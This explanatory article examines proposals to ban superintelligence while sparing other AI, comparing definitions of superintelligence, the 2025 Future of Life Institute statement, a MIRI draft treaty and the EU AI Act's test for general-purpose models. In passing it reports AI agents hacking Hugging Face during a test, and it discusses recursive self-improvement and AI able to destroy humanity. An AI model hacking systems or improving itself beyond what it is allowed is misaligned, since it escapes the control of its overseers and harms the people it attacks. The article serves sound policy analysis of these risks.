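# What a restriction on superintelligence alone would cover, and which AI systems it would leave untouched

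## What would it mean to restrict only superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. By most definitions nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed prohibiting or pausing superintelligence while leaving other AI alone. The best-known proposal is a 30-word statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released in October 2025. Bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament and a draft treaty take the same general approach. All of these proposals depend on governments being able to stop one kind of AI while people keep using and improving the rest.

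### Kinds of AI system

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a chess program. Other examples, from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), are programs that rank web search results or classify animal species. Narrow AI can be far better than any person at its task. No grandmaster can beat the best chess programs, but they are not superintelligent, because they can only play chess.

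A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract, drafting a lesson plan and finding a bug in software, and companies can build it into many products. "Model" here means the trained program itself, not the product around it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

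Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks without greatly exceeding them. An AGI could do any desk job about as well as a competent employee. Superintelligence would do all those jobs much better than the best people in each. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who signed the 2025 statement and described systems that could outthink humans at persuasion, hacking, research and politics as well as at mathematics and coding.

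An agent uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without needing approval for each one. If a traveller asks for help with a holiday, a chatbot writes an itinerary, whereas an agent can also compare flights and buy the tickets. Developers usually make an agent by giving a general-purpose model a web browser, a memory and some extra software, so the same model can run a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. Agents can also do damage. During an OpenAI test in summer 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week of debate at the United Nations followed, and Anthony Aguirre (2026) responded to it in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which he heads.

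Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it makes mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference is running a trained model, as happens each time the traveller asks the chatbot for an itinerary.

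### The October 2025 statement

The 2025 statement followed two other short public texts. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared in March 2023. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, in a single sentence that proposed no particular measure. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The 2025 statement took its purpose almost word for word from the *Statement on AI Risk*, which was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share a concern, but added a demand.

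The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A government could keep the prohibition even after both conditions were met, since the signatories ask only that nobody lift it sooner. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support would count as strong.

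Chase Hardin (2026) reported a poll on public support in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the launch that the institute's website now dates to the following March. The poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, cited the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure does not support that claim, because a person may want AI companies regulated without objecting to superintelligence.

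The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That pause would have stopped the next generation of ordinary chatbots. The 2025 statement targets a kind of system that nobody had yet built, and it has no end date and does not use an existing model as its threshold.

The preamble explicitly separates AI tools from superintelligence. It opens with the hope that "innovative AI tools" may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but it doesn't define these tools or attribute any dangers to them. It then says that many leading companies are pursuing superintelligence "alongside tools", and that superintelligence could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Other definitions of superintelligence are in circulation, some of them in draft laws. The preamble attributes every danger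 it lists, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction, to superintelligence.

Matt O'Brien (2025) covered the launch for the Associated Press in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's Turing Award, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, and O'Brien describes their inclusion as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter sent soon after the launch, the organisers counted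 eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign.

The number of people who have signed since is unclear. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site gives 134,015.

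### What the signatories asked for

Signatories describe the demand differently. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. thezvi, who also signed, takes it to cover only actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. On that reading, the prohibition would not affect ordinary AI as long as superintelligence is some way off. He added that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so they should expect a reasonable version to barely affect AI development in that time. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it makes the scope of the prohibition depend on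 a forecast, because the sooner people expect superintelligence, the more of today's work the same 30 words would stop.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any version a government could enforce would look much less attractive than the statement. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Ball's argument is stronger on scope, because an inspector can check a child's age, while there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence. Tegmark's example still supports stating an aim before working out a law. He told O'Brien that his aim was to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

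The organisers say they do not want to slow down AI in general. In the launch release, Hardin said the signatories wanted "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health, energy, education and other fields, rather than a slowdown in AI development. Aguirre made a similar point in September 2026, after 22 countries had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control and President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre wrote that controllable tools could drive scientific discovery and cure diseases.

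His demands went further than the statement. He called for licensing regimes under which companies would have to guarantee, before development and before release, that their systems are safe and controllable. He also asked for criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. Recursive self-improvement is a precursor, meaning something short of superintelligence that a proposal restricts because it could lead there. None of this contradicts the promise outright, since a licence is not a prohibition, but such a licensing regime would cover much AI that nobody calls superintelligent.

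### Training, running and research

What a restriction leaves untouched depends partly on whether it applies to training new AI systems, running existing ones, or research. Each affects ordinary users quite differently.

The 2023 letter applied to training, so GPT-4 and everything weaker would have stayed in service. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, but none of the major developers paused. Some of the 2025 signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, had also signed the 2023 letter. Elon Musk had signed it too, and according to O'Brien he was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

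One practical reason to target training is that its first and largest stage, pre-training, is hard to hide, because it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. But Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training, in which developers refine a finished base model, and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. A company under a ban on new pre-training runs could therefore keep improving its old models by refining them further, letting them work longer on each problem, or connecting them to better tools. A rule meant to freeze capabilities would have to cover at least some of these methods.

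A restriction on running AI systems affects users directly, because they can't use a chatbot that isn't allowed to run. It can also cover far more than the danger cited to justify it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate draft by Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement among its reasons, but it would halt the construction and upgrading of data centers for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. Existing centers could keep operating, but nobody could add new capacity, whether for superintelligence or for a homework helper.

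Developers also run models inside their own companies, out of public view, before releasing them or without releasing them at all. This matters particularly for recursive self-improvement, because the AI that would design the next AI is an already trained model running inside a laboratory. Neither a ban on releasing new products nor a cap on the size of training runs would necessarily stop it.

Research is the hardest of the three to restrict cleanly. The statement says "development", which could mean only building an actual system. But Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, and the signatory in Asia Times wrote that superintelligence research should stop. Ball's most specific objection was about research. He said a flat "never" would have troubled him less than a prohibition until somebody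 proves safety, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a prohibition.

A ban on all research into very capable AI would also prevent the statement's first condition for lifting the prohibition from being met. That condition is a scientific consensus on safety, which scientists can reach only by doing research. Bengio said at the launch that researchers must work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The prohibition therefore makes sense only if it exempts safety research. Somebody would then have to separate safety research from the rest, even though one experiment may make a model both easier to control and more capable.

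### The systems in between

Much of the public argument divides AI into tools and superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, for instance, classed current AI systems as "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", but they don't fit the usual meaning of that term. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by contrast with narrow AI, and a model that writes software, translates letters and answers questions about medicine is plainly not narrow in the way a chess program is.

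On most definitions, the general-purpose models of late 2026 are not superintelligent either, because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Models have since become a good deal stronger, but unevenly. A system that outperforms every human at some tasks but falls behind an ordinary person at others is not superintelligent if the term means outperforming all humans at essentially all tasks.

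Dividing AI into tools and superintelligence leaves out the systems that people use most. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by the start of 2026, and remarks by the statement's signatories do not settle which category those systems belong in. "Tools" could easily include a chatbot, but "tools that solve specific problems" suggests something narrower. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining why he signed, wanted "specific AI tools" for curing diseases and objected to AI that imitates humans, which is a fair description of what chatbots do. Sriram Krishnan, a critic of the statement, treated it as a ban on all AI and called it a "Stop AI" letter.

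Superintelligence is hard to restrict separately because most of the companies that want to build it also sell chatbots, and they expect to reach it by improving the same general-purpose models. Each model in that series is somewhat more capable than the one before, so a prohibition on superintelligence alone would have to pick a point in the series and forbid companies from going past it.

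## How is superintelligence defined?

Where that point falls depends on the definition of superintelligence. Definitions differ over whom a system has to outperform, at how many tasks and by how much. At least one is based on what the system could do to the world rather than on a list of tasks.

### From Good to the draft treaty

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this broad definition to argue that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be capable of recursive self-improvement, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But the argument depends only on the machine being good at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research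 but was bad at poetry could start the same process without meeting his definition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence less strictly, allowing a few exceptions to the "all". His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), tentatively defines a superintelligence as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition drops the comparison with the best human brains without specifying which humans to use instead, and it leaves open whose interest makes something a domain of interest.

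The Future of Life Institute's statement uses a definition similar to Bostrom's, but it refers to "all humans" and to cognitive tasks instead of domains. There are far more tasks than domains, and a system that excels at mathematics overall may still fail at some kinds of problem.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that contains the treaty, defines superintelligence in two ways. Its introduction describes AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's article on definitions covers any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance means it "could plan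 and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under the treaty's definition, a system could fail at any number of ordinary tasks and still be a superintelligence.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets the most demanding standard. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also work perhaps ten times faster than they do and win at virtually every kind of task. An AI that outperformed every individual human at everything could still fall short of this standard, although the 2025 statement would cover it on the most natural reading.

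### A formula for intelligence

All of these definitions use people as the yardstick. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. "Agent" here means anything that chooses actions, including a person. After each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. A coin-guessing game fits this scheme, and so does chess. An agent's intelligence is then

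Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent is π. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself.

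The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by its complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't be averaged equally. They favoured simple environments because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations of what it has seen. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum.

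The formula strongly favours systems that do well across many tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earned a very high reward at chess but could do nothing else, and chess carries little weight in the formula because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue would score lower than a crude learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A researcher can therefore find a short description of an environment but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is incomputable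 for the same reason.

The formula contains no threshold, so even an exact score would not settle whether a system counts as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, see this as an advantage. They treat intelligence as a continuum, so their discussion of how AI might develop doesn't depend on exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. But a law that permits AGI and forbids superintelligence would depend on that boundary.

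### Levels and scores

Two other frameworks come closer to something a regulator could test. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, sort AI systems by performance and by generality. A system's performance is how well it does compared with people, and its generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. Apart from a bottom level for things like calculators, their table looks like this, with examples from 2023:

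| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this is superintelligence |

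AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can, and Stockfish is a chess program. Both are classed as Level 5 narrow systems. A law against "superhuman AI" would ban them unless it was limited to Level 5 general systems.

A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%, since people have gaps too. They compare systems with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing would compare a model only with people who are literate and fluent in English. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that two columns are too few and proposed five degrees of generality. That is closer to how general-purpose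 models have developed, but a drafter would also have to choose which degree of generality a restriction requires.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, published a scoring system in the same month as the superintelligence statement, with Bengio and Tegmark among the co-authors. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities vary together, and from their work the paper takes ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100:

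| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The published scores stop at GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from this table. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

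The scale also can't show how far a model is beyond AGI, only how far it is from reaching it, because an AGI and a superintelligence would both score 100. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Since then, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI has produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A model that can do this gets the same 10 points as one that has mastered school algebra and calculus. For superintelligence itself, Hendrycks and colleagues restate Bostrom's 2014 definition.

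### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical model is far better than the best experts in seven of the ten domains but worse than the average adult in the other three. It forgets everything between sessions, makes up facts when its memory fails, and is bad at interpreting pictures. On a scale where an average adult scores 1 in each domain and a top expert scores 2, the model scores 5 in its seven strong domains and 0.5 in its three weak ones.

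The system's average score is 3.65, far above the expert's 2. Its lowest score is 0.5, half that of an average adult. It passes in seven of the ten domains, which is enough if the rule is "most domains" but not if the rule is nine out of ten. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is about 2.5. If its memory storage score fell from 0.5 to zero, the ordinary average would fall only to 3.6, but the geometric mean would fall to zero.

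Another weakness of the averages is that they depend on the choice of scale, and intelligence has no natural unit. If the testers had scored "far better than the best experts" as 2.5 instead of 5, the model's ordinary average would be 1.9 and it would no longer beat the expert. The minimum and the count of domains would give the same answers as before, because they depend only on whether the model is above or below a person.

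The number of superhuman domains also depends on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues divide mathematics into five parts, from arithmetic to calculus. If each part counted as a domain, the model would be superhuman in 11 of 14. If visual processing were split into its four parts instead, the figure would be 7 of 13. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to weighting domains equally, because a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything it learns.

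This model would not be superintelligent under most of the verbal definitions. Good's definition requires superhuman performance in all intellectual activities, and the one in the introduction to the MIRI treaty requires it in all cognitive tasks. The model falls short in three of the ten domains, which is also too many for definitions that say "practically every field", "virtually all domains" or "essentially all cognitive tasks". It would not even be an AGI under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its seven strong domains would earn 70 points, and half marks in the other three would bring the total to 85 out of 100.

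Under the levels framework, whether the model is a superintelligence depends on what percentage of tasks counts as "most", which the framework doesn't specify. Suppose each domain supplies a tenth of the tasks. If "most" means more than half, the model reaches Level 5 and is a superintelligence. If it means 90%, the model is at Level 1 at best, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023, because it does worse than the median skilled adult at 30% of the tasks. The universal intelligence formula would assign the model a number, if anyone could compute it, but that number wouldn't settle whether the model is a superintelligence. Under the treaty's definition, the answer depends on whether poor vision and memory would stop the model from destroying humanity, which can't be determined from the ten scores.

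Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the minimum. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The minimum is a reasonable way to describe general intelligence, but it would be too lenient as a legal test, because developers can work around a weakness without curing it. According to the same paper, they already give a model with no long-term memory a huge amount of text to read at the start of each session, and connect a model that makes up facts to a search engine. A drafter who used the minimum would at least have to require testing the model together with its tools.

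### The choices a drafter must make

A ban on AI that matches people would cover AGI, while a ban only on AI that exceeds them would leave AGI lawful. But the gap between matching people and exceeding them is smaller than it looks. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware. A company could run 50,000 copies of a lawful AGI at ten times human speed. No single copy would outperform a good professional, but together they might outperform a whole research field. To prevent that, the law would have to treat the copies as one system.

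The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" overlap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Genewein and colleagues think a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. A statute that used either term without defining it would leave a court to choose between these meanings. Most definitions of superintelligence also use words like "far", "greatly", "significantly" or "substantially", which require more than a narrow win over humans, without specifying the margin.

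Definitions of superintelligence differ in which humans they compare a system with. The average person is easy to beat at specialised tasks. Most people speak no Finnish, for example, so even a mediocre Finnish translator beats most of humanity. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Beating the best expert in each field is much harder, and also harder than beating the cleverest single person, since nobody is the best at everything. The statement's "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together.

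If superintelligence means outperforming all humans together, the standard moves as people get better tools. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues note, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They avoid this problem by limiting their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. The fix is sensible in theory, but no regulator could assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years to run the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that even existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and miss parts of human cognition.

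**How many tasks.** A definition that requires a system to outperform people at "all" tasks is the easiest to apply, but also the easiest to evade. Morris and colleagues observe that one can show a system falls short just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A developer could therefore keep a model legal by leaving it bad at something trivial. Requiring "most" tasks would prevent this, but it would ban systems with serious gaps, like the model in the example. Requiring only "a broad range" would prohibit even more useful AI, perhaps including any general-purpose model that had become better than experts at a long enough list of things. "Essentially all" is a compromise, and whoever enforces it would have to decide how many tasks that means.

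A law could also define superintelligence by its effects rather than its abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI this way, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Profit is a bad test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A government could observe whether AI had made human labour obsolete, but only after it had happened.

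The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence by what a system could do, so the definition can apply before any damage occurs. It also targets the danger directly, so it would cover a model that could end civilisation even if that model miscounted objects in pictures. But nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and the answer depends partly on the world's defences. Better protection against engineered diseases might mean that an unchanged system no longer met the definition. An ability test has neither problem, but it may miss a dangerous system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others.

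### Regulators and courts

One answer is that the law doesn't need a precise definition. Statutes forbid reckless driving and unreasonable risks without listing every case, and regulators and courts fill in the details. The American Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to act "in restraint of trade", and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that it was too vague. Too much precision can also defeat a ban's purpose. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban worded around today's machine learning would encourage researchers to look for methods it doesn't cover, but they accept that their own broad definition of AI needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

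Under their treaty, a technical body would propose changes to the definitions as AI develops. In urgent cases, the body's head could immediately change the numerical limits or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. Morris and colleagues would also need a process for making updates, since they think any good test of general ability must keep adding new tasks.

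The case for a precise definition is stronger when people can go to prison, as Aguirre wants for executives. American courts refuse to enforce a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to make up the standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that turned on whether a crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Courts upheld the Sherman Act partly because judges had been deciding what counted as restraint of trade long before Congress used the phrase, but no court has decided what counts as superintelligence.

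Defining superintelligence by the finished system's abilities would also leave executives with no reliable way to find out beforehand whether they were about to break the law. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and by then the offence would be complete.

A regulator could solve this by reviewing each project in advance and telling the company whether it may proceed. The criminal offence would then be proceeding without permission, which is easy to understand and prove, and the definition of superintelligence would only guide the regulator. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach. Their treaty limits the computing power used in training and counts any unauthorised project that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They use numerical limits partly to avoid disputes about wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States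 and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

That presumption might work between governments, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal trial, because prosecutors normally have to prove what the accused intended. A domestic law could drop the presumption and make exceeding the cap an offence. That would be precise enough for a criminal court, but someone could go to prison for training a model that nobody considers superintelligent.

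## What makes an AI system narrow, and where does the line blur?

Legislators who cannot define superintelligence precisely could instead list the AI that the law does not restrict. Narrow AI is the obvious candidate, but people call a system narrow for three different reasons. It may be able to do only one kind of task, its developers may have trained it for only one kind, or its owners may use it for only one kind. A chess program is narrow in all three senses, so it doesn't help with classifying systems that are narrow in only one or two.

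### Ability, training and use

Suppose a company sells a tutoring app that teaches fractions to eleven-year-olds. The company pays for access to a general-purpose model rather than training its own, instructs it to stick to arithmetic, and adds a friendly interface. The app is narrow in use, but the model can still draft a contract or find a bug in software, and a pupil who gets around the instructions may be able to use it for such tasks.

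The company might go further and train the model on thousands of recorded maths lessons. Under European Union law, that would rarely make it responsible for a new general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

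Training for a single task doesn't guarantee narrow ability either. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, so some people class it as narrow AI. Aguirre disagrees in *Keep the Future Human* because predicting text well takes many different abilities. To predict the next line of a worked equation, a model has to do some algebra, and to continue a conversation in French, it has to know some French. GPT-4 picked up many abilities that its developers neither intended nor predicted.

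A narrow job may require broad training. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses translation as an example. A translation program takes in one text, puts out another and stops. But people translate chemistry papers and marriage contracts, so the program benefits from knowledge of psychology, history and engineering as well as grammar. A law could therefore classify the program as general based on its knowledge or as narrow based on its task.

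Whether a system counts as narrow also depends on whether "general" describes the learning method or the finished product. *Keep the Future Human* lists MuZero as a general-purpose system. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go and dozens of Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had learned Go could not play anything else. Drexler warns against confusing the capacity to learn with the competence that results.

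Narrowness of ability matters most for safety, since a system's abilities determine what could go wrong. Aguirre suggests recognising narrow AI by its predictable scope. A top chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. The developers of a general-purpose model can't list in advance all the kinds of things it will be able to do. This criterion doesn't require a score or a comparison with humans, but it is much easier to show that a model has an unexpected ability than that it has none.

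Intended use is easier to check, because a regulator can read what the provider has written. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies uses such as recruitment and education as "high-risk", and it judges a system by the intended purpose its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, software that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen could be exempt, whereas software that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk. A system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

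Intended purpose works as a basis for regulating recruitment systems because the harm comes from how they are used. It would be a poor basis for exempting systems from a ban on superintelligence, since a developer can quickly rewrite the stated purpose without changing the model.

### The European Commission's test

The AI Act also provides the best working legal test of generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide the range must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and offer an indicator instead. A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video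 from text. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a thousand times as much compute.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data, and the Act treats such models as general. Language can be text, including computer code, or audio, including speech. Language has a special place in the test because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video models are usually narrower, but the Commission thought them flexible enough to include.

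An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP with no condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it to 10^23 FLOP after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and other non-commercial groups, whom the Act was not really aimed at. That threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

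The indicator is not the last word. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can only do a narrow set of tasks, and a model that falls short may be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission gives one example of a model that is in scope, trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP, and nine that are not:

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicator? |
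|---|---|---|
| Generates text, but cannot handle a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 | Yes |
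| Generates sound effects, and poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes |

Eight of these nine models use ten times the threshold, so size alone does not make a model general, and a law can leave an enormous weather model alone. But six of the nine meet the indicator, and only the exception excludes them. The Commission says the image-sharpening model is one that meets it, although strictly the indicator covers only images made from text. Sorting the models therefore depends mostly on human judgement about their range of tasks.

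All nine are also fairly easy cases. The list includes no model that writes only software or answers only medical or legal questions. Since code counts as text, a large coding model would meet the indicator, and its developer would have to argue that programming is a narrow set of tasks. That would be hard to argue, because programming can produce an accounting system, a video game or another AI model.

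The European Commission can tolerate this vagueness because the consequences for developers are modest. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, such as assessing serious risks, but may still build them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the same exception decided whether a company could build a model, companies would dispute its wording.

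A ban would also need a different starting point, because the Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A superintelligence might remain in that category throughout its early development. The more fundamental problem is that the test detects generality, and practically every chatbot is general. Legislators could use the test to exempt systems that are not general-purpose, but not to tell an ordinary general-purpose model from a superintelligent one.

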